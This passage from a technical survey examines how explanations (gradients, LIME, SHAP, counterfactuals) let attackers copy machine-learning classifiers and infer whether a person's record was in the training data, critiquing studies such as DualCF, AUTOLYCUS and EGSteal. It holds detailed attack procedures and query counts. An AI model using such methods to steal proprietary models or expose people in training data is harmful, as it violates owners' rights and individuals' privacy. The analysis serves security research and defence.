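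The gain also depended on the task and the training method. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, both attacks reached 92.5% after 2 million queries. On CIFAR-10, both reached only 72.1% when the attacker measured disagreement with KL divergence instead. Miura and colleagues blame vanishing gradients, which were too small to train the generator efficiently even when exact.

MEGEX also assumes that the interface returns the raw gradient of every class's confidence. According to the survey, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were useful substitutes for the raw gradient on SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, but less effective on CIFAR-10. Milli and colleagues' surrogate could learn almost as well from smoothed gradients as from raw ones. But MEGEX puts the returned gradient into an exact formula for the slope at one image, so averaging over neighbouring images introduces an error.

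### Choosing the next query

LIME and Shapley values don't usually contain a complex model's parameters, but they show which features are worth changing. *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) uses them to choose queries, then trains a surrogate model on the labels the target returns.

The attacker starts with a few real records and asks for an explanation of each. For each of the three most important features, the attacker makes new records with that feature changed and queues them for later queries. LIME gives an interval for each feature, so the attacker can move the value just past its edge. In one example from a crop dataset, this changes a humidity of 91.71 to 88.49. SHAP gives each feature's importance but no target value, so the attacker has to choose a step size and try both directions. The attacker also limits the number of records per class so that common classes don't use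 up the query budget.

The table compares AUTOLYCUS with older attacks that agreed with the target on every test record.

| Target | Fidelity of AUTOLYCUS | Queries by AUTOLYCUS | Queries by older attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flowers), decision tree | 100% | 10 | 246 or 361 |
| Iris, logistic regression | 100% | 100 | 644 |
| Adult (census), logistic regression | 99.8% | 1,000 | 1,485 |
| Adult, decision tree | 93.7% | 1,000 | 18,323 or 244,188 |

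The last row shows the largest reduction in queries, but it compares an approximate copy with a complete one. The last 6% of a decision tree may take the most queries to copy, since it includes branches that few records reach. The older figures also come from other papers, in which attackers saw different outputs.

For a logistic regression on breast cancer records, Oksuz and colleagues claim that AUTOLYCUS needed 6.4 times fewer queries than equation solving, which works out the weights from confidence scores. The older equation-solving paper gave no count for this dataset, so Oksuz and colleagues guessed a number between its results for Iris and Adult. That guess looks much too high, because a two-class model with 30 features has 31 unknowns, and 31 well-chosen queries are enough to find them if the scores are exact. AUTOLYCUS used 100 queries, but without seeing the scores.

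It is also unclear how much the explanations helped. On the breast cancer data, a surrogate trained only on the attacker's starting records, with no queries, was already fairly accurate. On a mushroom dataset, most surrogates built using SHAP were hardly more accurate than one trained only on the starting records. The experiments lack a comparison with an attacker who follows the same procedure but picks the three features at random.

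AUTOLYCUS fails on images when LIME or SHAP scores individual pixels. The scores are all about equally small, so an attacker can't use them to choose which pixels to change, and changing three pixels would improve the surrogate very little. An attack on images would need explanations that score whole regions.

Industrial networks produce the kind of tabular data that suits this approach. Sánchez Collado (2026) concludes in the dissertation *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* that explanations make extraction easier. The dissertation includes model stealing from an intrusion detector for Siemens's S7 protocol. Milli and colleagues' proof requires querying arbitrary points, which an attacker can't do here because altered traffic still has to follow the protocol and be physically plausible.

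### Training the copy to give the same reasons

An attacker can also train the surrogate to match the explanations along with the labels. Suppose the attacker has queried only (1, 1), which the example classifier flags, and (0, 0), which it does not. The rule "flag if a is above 0.5" fits both labels, but it ignores b, so the attacker can reject it if the attribution gives b more weight than a.

Yan and colleagues' DTMEA trains an image surrogate on both predictions and explanations. According to the survey by Oksuz and colleagues, it improved the surrogate's accuracy by up to 1.53 points on Fashion-MNIST and 7.45 on CIFAR-100, in addition to its gains on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The explanations helped more on the photographs, where a surrogate trained on labels alone had more room to improve.

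Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic*, applied the idea to graph neural networks, which can classify molecules by treating atoms as points and bonds as links. The explanation gives each atom an importance score. Different models produce scores on different scales, so their attack, EGSteal, matches only the order of the atoms. For every pair in which the target ranks atom i above atom j, the surrogate pays a penalty of

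−log σ(Eᵢ − Eⱼ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t)

and E is the surrogate's own importance score. If the surrogate scores the two atoms 3 and 1, the penalty is 0.13. If it scores them 1 and 3, the penalty is 2.13.

EGSteal also uses the explanation to create training data without further queries. It removes or rewires atoms that are unimportant to the target's prediction and keeps the old label, on the assumption that the prediction would not have changed.

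The table shows how many percentage points of fidelity EGSteal gained over a surrogate trained on predictions alone, for five explanation methods and two sets of molecules.

| Explanation returned | NCI109 | AIDS |
|---|---|---|
| Graph-CAM | +11.59 | +5.60 |
| Grad-CAM | +11.03 | +4.50 |
| Gradient | +4.10 | +0.75 |
| GNNExplainer | +3.35 | −1.15 |
| PGExplainer | +3.59 | −1.55 |

The two CAM methods help most, probably because the surrogate computes its own scores with Graph-CAM. On the AIDS dataset, the attacker would have done better without the explanations from the last two methods.

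A surrogate model that matches the target's explanations more closely does not always match its predictions more closely. On NCI109 with PGExplainer, the rank correlation between the two models' explanations was 0.64 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), and fidelity, the share of predictions on which the models agreed, was 78%. With Graph-CAM, the correlation was only 0.36, but fidelity was 86%. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence of successful extraction, particularly when the attacker trained the surrogate to produce it.

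Ma and colleagues also adapted Milli and colleagues' gradient matching to molecules. On NCI1, another dataset, it reached 76.6% fidelity, compared with 76.2% for predictions alone. An adaptation of one of Yan and colleagues' attacks reached 71.3%, while EGSteal reached 87.8%. The large reduction in queries seen on images evidently doesn't extend to every kind of model.

EGSteal did not always achieve the highest fidelity. On a dataset of HIV-related molecules, its fidelity was 95.5%, compared with 97.6% for the best prediction-only attack. That attack's result was identical in all five runs, as would happen if its copy always predicted the more common class. EGSteal ranked the molecules better, with an AUC of 0.66 against 0.60.

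### Counting queries fairly

The same explanation can look decisive or unimportant depending on the query budget. In the MEGEX experiment on CIFAR-10, gradients added 38.5 points of accuracy after 1 million queries but 11.7 after 20 million. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend plotting fidelity against the number of queries and comparing how many queries each attack needs to reach the same fidelity. Fidelity also depends on the test inputs, so showing that an attack copied the whole function, including a decision tree's rare branches, requires testing on points from across the input space.

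The amount of information returned per request also varies widely. Ten gradients for 784-pixel images contain at least 7,840 numbers, and 1,000 predictions with scores for ten classes contain 10,000. By that count, Milli and colleagues' attacker received a similar amount of data with a hundredth of the requests. In MEGEX, a single explanation of a CIFAR-10 image contains 30,720 slopes, one for each combination of the 3,072 input values and ten classes.

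LIME and model-agnostic SHAP run the model many times to produce each explanation. At 1,000 runs per explanation, an attacker needs 100 queries to get 100 explanations from the service, but 100,000 to produce them by running LIME from outside. The outside attacker might train a better surrogate by using those 100,000 queries to collect labels directly. Researchers need to specify whether they are reporting the number of explanation requests or the number of model runs.

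An attacker's query count should also include failed attempts. Miura and colleagues restarted any run whose surrogate was still below 40% accuracy after 10 million queries. Their averages leave out those runs, but a real attacker would have had to make those queries too.

The same rules would apply to language models that give their reasons in words. The 13 extraction studies in the survey attack image, tabular and graph models, so they don't measure whether written reasons speed up copying. A fair test would train the same surrogate twice on answers to the same questions, once with reasons and once without. It would also have to account for reply length, since a paragraph of reasons gives the surrogate far more text to learn from than a one-word answer.

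## Model extraction from counterfactuals

The nearest counterfactual gives an attacker a point on the decision boundary and the slope of the score there. A gradient gives the slope at the input, which may be quite different from the slope at the boundary if the model is curved. In the running example, the step from (1, 1) to (0.76, 0.68) has the same 3-to-4 ratio as the weights and ends on the boundary, so the boundary must be 3a + 4b = 5, and one exact counterfactual is enough to determine the classifier. The attacker may not even have to send a query, because a leaked letter containing an applicant's record and its nearest counterfactual provides both points.

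Counterfactuals can convey the internal logic of a linear model. *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) reports an earlier argument by some researchers that counterfactuals explain a decision without conveying a model's internal logic, because each one covers only a few dependencies for one input. When the decision boundary is curved, a counterfactual reveals the nearby part precisely but not the rest.

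In *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) prove that the line from an input to its nearest counterfactual meets any smooth decision boundary at a right angle. If a ball is centred on the input and has the counterfactual on its surface, no part of the boundary can lie inside it, because there would then be a nearer counterfactual. The ball therefore touches the boundary without crossing it, so the two share a tangent plane at the counterfactual. The line is a radius of the ball, so it is perpendicular to that plane.

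### Training a copy on the answers

In practice, counterfactual generators often miss the nearest point across the decision boundary, so many attacks train a surrogate model instead of solving for the boundary. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs published the first attack of this kind in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020). The attacker requests a label and a counterfactual for each record in a set, then trains a neural network on the records and their counterfactuals. Each counterfactual has the opposite label from its record, so the training set is balanced even when one class is rare. Kuppa and Le-Khac also used counterfactuals to add examples across classes when they copied a network detector.

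DiCE generated the counterfactuals, which could be far from the input. For a 33-year-old professional who the model predicted would earn no more than $50,000 a year, one counterfactual had a doctorate, a capital gain of $33,703 and a working week one hour shorter.

On the Adult census data, an attacker with real records from the same source reached a fidelity of 94% to 95% with 1,000 queries. An attacker who knew only the distribution of each individual feature, and so had to invent records, reached about 93%. An attacker who knew nothing about the data reached 84% to 86%. Knowing the target's architecture made no significant difference.

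For comparison, a surrogate trained only on labels, with 8,059 real records, agreed with the target 81.3% of the time. Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that even their least informed attacker beat a traditional attack with eight times as many labels, and Oksuz and colleagues repeat the comparison. But the label-only training probably failed, because a model that gives everyone the same answer would score about as well. The label-only surrogate predicted people's true incomes correctly only 76.1% of the time, and about 76% of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less. On a set of Taiwanese credit card records, it was right 77.9% of the time, and 77.9% of those customers did not default. If the training did fail, a constant answer agrees with the Adult target about 81% of the time, which makes 93% a decent copy and 84% to 86% a poor one.

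Fidelity rose when the service returned three, five or seven counterfactuals per query. DiCE chooses these sets by balancing closeness to the input against diversity, so that people can pick the change that suits them. This diversity also shows the attacker different parts of the boundary. In the running example, a service might offer one option that changes only b, (1, 0.5), and another that changes only a, (1/3, 1). Neither is the nearest counterfactual, but the line through them is the boundary, 3a + 4b = 5.

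### Answers that overshoot the boundary

Suppose the service returns the counterfactual (0.7, 0.6) for the input (1, 1). It lies in the right direction from the input, but 0.1 past the boundary. A surrogate trained on only these two points tends to put its boundary midway between them, at 3a + 4b = 5.75. If inputs are spread evenly over the unit square, this surrogate agrees with the target on 90% of them, but it flags only 39% of the inputs that the target flags.

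The size of the error depends on the query. If the attacker starts from (1, 0.6), which is much closer to the boundary, the same overshoot puts the midpoint at 3a + 4b = 4.95. Wang and colleagues call this error decision boundary shift and attribute it to queries that lie far from the boundary. An attacker can reduce the shift by sending more queries, but that uses up the query budget.

The DualCF attack sends the counterfactual back as a new query. If the counterfactual is (0.7, 0.6), the service might return (0.82, 0.76), which is 0.1 past the boundary in the other direction. The midpoint of the pair, (0.76, 0.68), is on the true boundary. DualCF discards the original input and trains the surrogate on such pairs, keeping both points in the same training batch.

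One pair is enough to copy a linear model exactly, provided the service overshoots the decision boundary by the same distance on both sides. If it overshot by 0.1 one way and 0.3 the other, the midpoint would be 0.1 off. Wang and colleagues could not extend the proof to nonlinear models, so they tested neural networks on two artificial datasets and three real ones. DualCF and a variant that keeps the original input, DualCFX, made the best copies when queries were few, and the gap closed as queries increased. Stopping the generator at a probability of 0.6 or 0.9 made little difference, because a trained network's predicted probability rises from one to the other over a short distance.

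DualCF needs a service that explains both kinds of decision, but a lender has little reason to tell successful applicants what would have got them declined. Dissanayake and Dutta designed an attack for services that explain only unfavourable decisions. Ordinary training pushes the surrogate's probability that the counterfactual (0.7, 0.6) is unflagged as close to 1 as possible, which moves the surrogate's boundary away from that point and towards the query. Their training rule, counterfactual clamping, penalises the surrogate only when this probability is below 0.5, so the boundary can settle near the counterfactual.

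After 400 queries, clamping raised average fidelity on held-out records from 91% to 94% on Adult, from 92% to 96% on COMPAS (records of criminal defendants), and from 91% to 96% on HELOC (applications for home-equity credit). Answers from both sides still help. In a test on HELOC with 100 starting records, clamping reached 90% with one-sided answers, while DualCFX reached 97% with two-sided ones. With the same data as DualCFX, clamping reached 98%. Part of DualCFX's lead over one-sided clamping comes from making more requests per starting record.

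*Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (2025) proposes a surrogate model for attackers who can make only a few queries. It builds the surrogate from prototypes, which are representative points for each class.

### Surrounding a curved boundary with tangents

Suppose a model approves every input inside a circle of radius 1 and declines the rest. The nearest counterfactual to each declined input lies on the circle and gives the attacker the tangent at that point. Because the approved region is convex, all of it lies on the inner side of every tangent. Four evenly spaced tangents form a square of area 4 around the circle, which has area 3.14, so the excess is 0.86. Eight tangents reduce the excess to 0.17, and 16 reduce it to 0.04.

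With more features, the tangents are planes and the shape they enclose is called a polytope. Dissanayake and Dutta use this construction to bound the copy's expected error, which is the share of evenly spread inputs on which it disagrees with the target. As the number of random queries n grows, the error with d features shrinks in proportion to

n^(−2/(d−1)).

The boundary has d − 1 dimensions, so n points on it are about n^(−1/(d−1)) apart. The gap between a smooth surface and its tangent plane grows with the square of the distance from the point of contact, so the gap is about n^(−2/(d−1)).

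With two features, doubling the queries cuts the error to a quarter, as with the circle. With ten features, halving the error takes about 23 times as many queries, and with 21 features it takes 1,024 times as many. Errors in the experiments fell faster than the formula predicts, so these figures overstate how many more queries an attacker needs.

The bound requires a smooth, convex boundary. If the declined region is the convex one, the attacker can still use the tangents, but needs much denser queries to space them evenly. If the boundary bends both ways, neither region is an intersection of half-spaces, so the argument fails.

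ReLU networks have boundaries made of flat pieces, which allows a different guarantee. Divide the input space into cells small enough that the boundary is flat within each one. A single nearest counterfactual in a cell then reveals all of the boundary there. If the boundary passes through k cells, and each cell receives the counterfactuals of at least a share v of all inputs, n random queries recover the whole boundary with a probability of at least

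1 − k(1 − v)^n.

With k = 100 cells that each receive at least v = 1% of queries on average, 1,000 queries succeed at least 99.6% of the time. If the smallest share is only 0.1%, the same guarantee takes about 10,000 queries. More complicated models have more cells and smaller shares, but an attacker can't calculate k or v without knowing the model.

The formula also shows that an attacker needs more queries when the service explains only flagged inputs. In the running example, only 1/6 of the unit square is flagged, so ten random queries have an 84% chance of producing at least one counterfactual. If the service explains both classes, the first query reveals the line.

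### Exact recovery of linear models

Linear models are less capable than neural networks, but banks and other regulated firms still use them because they are easy to interpret. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, work out how many queries are enough to recover one exactly. For a model with p features, the count depends mainly on how the service measures distance:

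| What the service returns | Euclidean or another smooth distance | L1 or L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual | 1 | p + 1 |
| Nearest robust counterfactual | 1, plus 1 label query | p + 1, plus p + 1 label queries |

The L1 distance is the sum of the changes to all features, and the L∞ distance is the largest single change. Services may prefer L1 because it tends to produce advice that changes few features. Under L1, the nearest counterfactual to (1, 1) is (1, 0.5), because b has the larger weight and changing it alone requires the smallest total change. But a classifier with the boundary a + 4b = 3 would give the same counterfactual, so the attacker has learned one point on the boundary and which feature has the larger weight, but not the ratio of the weights.

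A second query at (0.5, 1) returns (0.5, 0.875), and the line through the two answers is 3a + 4b = 5. A query at (1, 0.9) would have added no information, because it returns (1, 0.5) again. The general attack therefore uses its first answer to learn the direction in which the service moves inputs, then picks starting points whose counterfactuals are sure to be independent. For 1,000 features, switching from Euclidean to L1 distance raises the number of queries needed from 1 to 1,001, which is no more than the number of plain scores an attacker would need.

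A robust counterfactual stays valid if it is shifted slightly, because the service requires every point within some radius of it to be unflagged too. With a radius of 0.1, the nearest robust counterfactual to (1, 1) is (0.7, 0.6), and an attacker who knows the radius can step 0.1 back toward (1, 1) to reach the boundary. Otto and colleagues find that robustness doubles the number of queries needed under L1 or L∞, because the attacker also asks for each input's label. Most explanation interfaces return the label with the explanation, so the attacker may not need any extra queries. Hiding the radius would protect the model more, although an attacker could still use DualCF's midpoint to find the boundary if the service explains both classes.

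These counts assume the service always finds the exact optimum and features can take any real value. Suppose b could only move in steps of 0.2 and a were fixed. The service would return (1, 0.4) for (1, 1), since (1, 0.6) is still flagged. The attacker would learn that the boundary lies between 0.4 and 0.6, but not that it is at 0.5. Categorical features such as occupation cause the same problem, because there are no values between two occupations where the boundary could lie.

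### Rebuilding trees box by box

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so its boundary consists of flat pieces at right angles to the axes. The same is true of a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, use this to rebuild both kinds of model exactly. Their Tree Reconstruction Attack works as follows:

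1. Treat the whole input space as one box and query its centre.
2. Ask for the nearest counterfactual inside the box.
3. If there is one, each feature that changed reveals a threshold. Split the box there and put the new boxes on the list.
4. If there is none, the whole box has one class and needs no further work.
5. Repeat until the list is empty.

For example, a classifier might flag a point if a is above 2/3 and b is above 3/4. The centre of the unit square, (0.5, 0.5), is unflagged, and the nearest flagged point is just past (2/3, 3/4), which reveals both thresholds. The attacker then splits the square at a = 2/3 and the right-hand part at b = 3/4. One query in each of the three boxes finds no counterfactual within that box, so after four queries in total the attacker has recovered the rule and proved it complete.

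Unlucky layouts take far more queries. With n thresholds spread over p features, the worst case is on the order of (n/p)^p queries, because the attacker has to query every cell of the grid the thresholds form. That is about 100 queries for 20 thresholds on two features, but ten billion for 100 thresholds on ten. Khouna and colleagues also compare their attacker with one who already knows the tree and only has to confirm it. With one threshold on each of two features, their attacker needs 7 queries in the worst case and the other needs 5. They prove that no attack that splits boxes in this way can guarantee a better ratio.

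The trees and forests in the experiments were much easier to extract than the worst case. On COMPAS, the attack rebuilt a forest of 100 trees and about 6,900 nodes in an average of 130 queries. Across forests of different sizes, the number of queries grew roughly as the number of nodes to the power 0.38, so a forest with twice as many nodes took about 30% more queries. COMPAS has only five features, three of them yes-or-no, so the trees in a forest can easily repeat each other.

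The surrogate attacks by Aïvodji and colleagues and Wang and colleagues were each given a fixed allowance of 3,000 queries on the same forests, and their copies reached a fidelity of 98% to 100%. They may not have needed all 3,000, so the result does not show that the tree attack needs 23 times fewer queries. The tree attack's clearer advantage is that it alone proves its copy is exact.

Against single trees, the attack usually took orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding, an older exact method that needs the service to identify the leaf each input reaches. The gap narrowed for large trees on Adult and a student performance dataset. These two datasets had the most features, 41 and 43, partly because each category had become its own yes-or-no column.

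The attack needs what *Cutpurse* calls a restricted counterfactual oracle, a service that searches only inside a box the attacker chooses. A recourse tool that lets users set limits on each feature is close to this. The search must also be exhaustive. If a generator stops too early and reports that a box contains no counterfactual, the attacker will label the whole box with one class and miss any thresholds inside it.

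### How much exactness matters

Dissanayake and Dutta tested their surrogate attack with six counterfactual generators on a HELOC network. The table gives fidelity after 200 queries, first with ordinary training and then with clamping.

| Counterfactuals returned | Held-out records | Evenly spread inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest by Euclidean distance | 93%, 96% | 93%, 95% |
| Sparse (nearest by L1 distance) | 94%, 96% | 91%, 95% |
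| Actionable (DiCE with four features fixed) | 95%, 95% | 93%, 94% |
| Nearest real record from the favourable class | 94%, 96% | 94%, 95% |
| Robust (ROAR) | 93%, 95% | 92%, 92% |
| Realistic (C-CHVAE, based on an autoencoder) | 78%, 82% | 85%, 78% |

Only C-CHVAE hindered the attacker much. Like C-CHVAE, the other alternatives to the Euclidean method often returned points well inside the favourable region. Such points would ruin an exact calculation, but a trained surrogate could still learn from them. With C-CHVAE, clamping made the copy worse on evenly spread inputs, as one might expect, because clamping relies on counterfactuals being near the boundary.

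The target's complexity also matters. Networks whose output changed more sharply with the input were harder to copy. All the networks in these studies were small and built for tabular data. Dissanayake and Dutta's guarantees don't cover decision trees, because a tree's output jumps at each threshold.

Exact counterfactuals can be worse than approximate ones for training a surrogate. Khouna and colleagues ran the two older surrogate attacks on both DiCE's approximate counterfactuals and provably nearest ones. The approximate ones usually produced better copies, probably because they were more varied. A provider that returns rougher counterfactuals may stop an attacker from solving for the model but make it easier to train a good imitation. Noise added for differential privacy is meant to hide individual records, not the decision boundary.

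## What counterfactuals reveal about people in the training data

Counterfactuals can leak information about people in two ways. The distance between an input and its counterfactual gives some evidence of whether the model was trained on that input, and the counterfactual itself may be a copy of someone else's record. A service that switches from real records to synthetic counterfactuals stops copying people's data but still reveals the distance.

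### What a distance of 0.4 says about membership

The example classifier's nearest counterfactual to (1, 1) is 0.4 away. To use that distance as evidence that (1, 1) was in the training data, an attacker has to know what the distance would have been if the model had never trained on that point.

If the classifier has not trained on (1, 1) and takes one training step on it, with the same step size of 0.5, the weights rise to about 3.06 and 4.06, the constant rises to −4.94, and the distance grows from 0.40 to 0.43. The same kind of step on (1, 0.6) increased its distance from 0.08 to 0.17. A single threshold can't separate members from non-members here, because any threshold low enough to identify (1, 0.6) as a member at 0.17 would also misclassify (1, 1) as a member at 0.40, before the classifier had trained on it.

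*On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) tests the single threshold and a likelihood-ratio attack like Huang and colleagues', but with the counterfactual's distance in place of the attribution's size. To save computation, the likelihood-ratio attack uses only shadow models trained without the record. It fits a normal distribution to the logarithms of the record's counterfactual distances under these models, and classifies the record as a member if its distance under the target model is above, for example, the 99th percentile.

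If the logarithms of the non-member distances have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the typical distances are 0.08 for (1, 0.6) and 0.40 for (1, 1), then the 99th percentiles are about 0.14 and 0.72. The attack identifies (1, 0.6) as a member because its distance, 0.17, is above the 99th percentile, but it misses (1, 1), whose distance of 0.43 is below it. The attack needs only one counterfactual from the target model and doesn't use the model's confidence or the record's true label.

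### Mostly near chance

Pawelczyk and colleagues attacked neural networks trained on 5,000 records each from Adult, HELOC and a dataset of hospital patients with diabetes. The table gives the results of the likelihood-ratio attack.

| Records | Counterfactual generator | AUC | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | SCFE (gradient search) | 0.499 | 1.6% |
| Adult | Growing Spheres (random search) | 0.510 | 1.0% |
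| Adult | C-CHVAE (autoencoder) | 0.507 | 1.3% |
| HELOC | SCFE | 0.583 | 1.4% |
| HELOC | Growing Spheres | 0.503 | 3.7% |
| HELOC | C-CHVAE | 0.679 | 5.1% |
| Diabetes | SCFE | 0.505 | 1.1% |
| Diabetes | Growing Spheres | 0.505 | 1.6% |

On Adult and Diabetes, the attack is barely better than guessing. The best case, HELOC with C-CHVAE, worked only after Pawelczyk and colleagues reversed the rule and treated an unusually small distance as the sign of a member. They attribute this to C-CHVAE's use of a generative model to produce counterfactuals, since such models tend to generate points close to their training records. This effect can outweigh the tendency of training to move the classifier's decision boundary away from members.

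Reversing the rule explains only part of the gain, because the single threshold had an AUC of 0.487 in the same setting and reversing it would give only 0.513. The rest must come from judging each record separately. An attacker would still have to know which direction to use before seeing the answers.

These datasets all have fewer than 50 features. On synthetic data, the gap between the distances of members and non-members grew with the number of features, and the likelihood-ratio attack on linear models even beat attacks that knew the model's error. A larger neural network helped the attacker a great deal with 150 features, but not with 50.

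Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, repeated the likelihood-ratio test on four datasets with four generators. It performed near chance in 14 of the 16 combinations. The two exceptions, both on COMPAS, had AUCs of 0.652 and 0.572. It is unclear whether they ran the test in the right direction, because they treat a large distance as a sign of non-membership, which matches the algorithm Pawelczyk and colleagues printed but contradicts the reasoning in Pawelczyk and colleagues' own text. Reversing the answers would hardly change the conclusion, since none of the 14 AUCs would rise above 0.53.

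### One query per person

XposedMIA infers membership without shadow models. The attacker converts whatever explanation the service returns into a distance, then compares it with a threshold chosen using records whose membership the attacker already knows.

With a counterfactual, the distance is simply the size of the change. With LIME, it comes from the local line. Hamdache and colleagues fit LIME to the probability of the predicted class and treat 0.5 as the boundary, so if e is the list of coefficients and b the constant,

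d = |e · x + b − 0.5| / ‖e‖.

The formula only approximates the true distance. If LIME sampled only inputs very close to (1, 1), its coefficients would be about (0.31, 0.42), and the formula would give 0.38/0.52 = 0.73 instead of the true 0.4. At (1, 0.6) it would give 0.08, which is correct. The formula overestimates the distance where the probability has flattened out, which could help the attacker, because models tend to make more confident predictions for members.

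The attacker calibrates the threshold in two stages. The attacker first tries every observed distance as a threshold, predicting membership either above or below it, and keeps the direction that gives the highest accuracy. The attacker then picks the threshold in that direction at which accuracy on members and non-members is most nearly equal. Suppose three known members have distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and three known non-members have 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The rule "member if above 0.4" classifies five of the six correctly, so larger distances indicate members. But it classifies all three non-members correctly and only two of the three members. In the second stage, the attacker therefore picks 0.3, which classifies two of three correctly in each group.

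The table shows the attack's accuracy on balanced or nearly balanced tests, where guessing would score about 50%. The last column shows results for a much simpler attack that labels a record a member whenever the model classifies it correctly.

| Dataset | Features | LIME | NICE | Wachter | Growing Spheres | Correct means member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 600 | 85% | 85% | 92% | 95% | 69% |
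| Location | 446 | 71% | 74% | 80% | 80% | 66% |
| Texas-100 | 6,170 | 64% | 63% | 76% | 82% | 65% |
| Adult | 14 | Near chance | 51% | 49% | 49% | – |

Attack performance on Adult is at chance here, as it was for Pawelczyk and colleagues. The two studies' results therefore probably differ more because of the data and the models than because of the attack. Hamdache and colleagues attribute the Adult result to the dataset's few features and a lack of overfitting.

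On Texas-100, LIME alone and NICE alone do slightly worse than the simple attack. The simple attack needs the record's true label and XposedMIA does not, but an attacker who has the label gains nothing by switching to either explanation.

For images, the attack reached 72% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on CIFAR-100 with SEDC, which blurs regions of the picture until the label changes. It reached 84% and 75% with DiVE, which alters the picture through an autoencoder. Members had smaller distances than non-members under DiVE, as with C-CHVAE. Hamdache and colleagues trained DiVE's autoencoder on images from the classifier's own training set, so the attack may partly detect what the autoencoder memorised. Training the autoencoder on other images would show how much of the leak comes from the classifier.

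A reply of "no explanation available" can also be evidence that a person was in the training data. Growing Spheres stops searching at a maximum radius, and on Texas-100 it found a counterfactual for 95.9% of non-members but only 78.4% of members. With equal numbers of each, about 84% of the people for whom it found nothing would be members.

Hamdache and colleagues do not report true-positive rates at low false-positive rates. Their best result, 95% on Purchase-100, comes with a false-positive rate of roughly 5%, so it can't show how many members the attack would find while making very few false positives.

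#### Where the known members come from

The main results for tabular data used 270 or 300 known members and as many known non-members for calibration, but the comparison with other attacks lists only 30 calibration queries. Still, the attack seems to work with little calibration data. For Wachter counterfactuals on Purchase-100, 30 records of each kind gave 92.8% accuracy, as good as the full set. With two of each, the threshold was unstable, and the attack correctly identified 98.8% of members but only 73.6% of non-members.

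For many attackers, finding even 30 known members is harder than sending the queries. Hamdache and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get them from a leak of some training records or by having helped train a shared model. A hospital that contributed patient records to a joint model knows hundreds of members and can use patients who arrived later as non-members. But a threshold set on its own patients may not work for other contributors' patients if the two groups differ. An attacker with no known members would have to estimate the threshold another way, such as with shadow models, and would lose the attack's main advantage.

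### Counterfactuals and differential privacy

*Explanations Leak* tests how much counterfactuals help an attacker who already has shadow models and sees the target's probabilities. On a dataset of brainwave readings (EEG), which the model uses to predict whether a person's eyes are open, counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%. Precision hardly changed, at 70% and 71%.

The attack used the counterfactuals both as extra data for the shadow models and as evidence about the target record, so some of the gain could come from better shadow models.

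One defence was to train the model with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the result. A number ε sets the limit, and a smaller ε means more noise and stronger protection. Without this defence, the EEG model was 96% accurate.

| ε | Accuracy of the EEG model | Attack without counterfactuals | Attack with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 26% | 43% |
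| 3 | 87% | 27% | 79% |
| 5 | 88% | 38% | 74% |
| 10 | 90% | 57% | 68% |

At ε = 3, the defence lowered the model's accuracy by nine points, yet the attack with counterfactuals still did slightly better than it had against the undefended model. The attack also did better at ε = 3 than at ε = 10, although protection should weaken as ε grows. Five runs per setting may be too few to rank the settings reliably.

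The low figures don't prove safety either, because an attacker could reverse the answers and turn 26% into 74%, as with Kuppa and Le-Khac's noise defence. Separate error rates for members and non-members would have shown whether the noise removed the signal or only made this particular attack give wrong answers.

There is a reason to expect counterfactuals to weaken this defence. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that if the whole process that produces the counterfactual satisfies differential privacy, no attacker's average accuracy on members and non-members can exceed

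1/2 + (1 − e^−ε)/2.

The limit is about 82% at ε = 1 and 98% at ε = 3, so even when it applies, it rules out a strong attack only when ε is small. But *Explanations Leak* added noise only when training the model, and it generated the counterfactuals with NICE. Because NICE builds counterfactuals from stored records, the guarantee covers the model but not the data that NICE copies from those records.

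The other defence was active learning, which starts with a small training set and repeatedly adds the records the model is least confident about. A record the model never trains on can't be exposed as a member. For a set of Wi-Fi readings, the model reached full accuracy with 10% of the available records, so the other 90% were safe from this attack. On EEG data it needed 77%, and counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 50% to 72%. The records used for training are the ones that were hardest for the model to classify, which may include records of the most unusual people.

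Combining the defences did not protect those records. With active learning followed by private training at ε = 10, 56% of the EEG model's training records stayed hidden from an attack that didn't use counterfactuals, but 9% stayed hidden from one that did.

### An attack without the model

Babaei and colleagues describe an attack that query limits can't stop, because the attacker has no access to the model and sends it no queries. The attacker has only a set of counterfactuals that other people received and 500 records from the same population, and treats the counterfactuals as synthetic data. If more counterfactuals lie close to a person's record than expected for that population, the record probably helped shape them.

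They averaged the scores of several attacks of this kind. The AUC was 0.60 to 0.69 on COMPAS and 0.49 to 0.53 on the other three datasets. They conclude that realistic counterfactuals leak more, but the highest AUC, 0.694, came from SCFE, whose counterfactuals are synthetic.

One generator, a version of DiCE, returns native counterfactuals, so the attacker needs little statistical analysis. Anyone whose exact record appears among the counterfactuals is probably a member. On Adult, a simple attack based on distance to the counterfactuals found 8.2% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, while the averaged attack found 3.1%. On ACS Income, a newer census dataset, the figures were 4.8% and 1.7%. The attacker there had 10,000 counterfactuals from a training set of about 120,000 records, which could include at most about 8% of those records, so a larger set of counterfactuals would expose more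 people.

### When the answer is somebody's record

Babaei and colleagues also counted how many training records each counterfactual matched exactly. The averages were as follows:

| Dataset | DiCE returning real records | NICE |
|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 1.01 | 0.11 |
| Adult | 1.22 | 0.76 |
| COMPAS | 3.45 | 3.02 |
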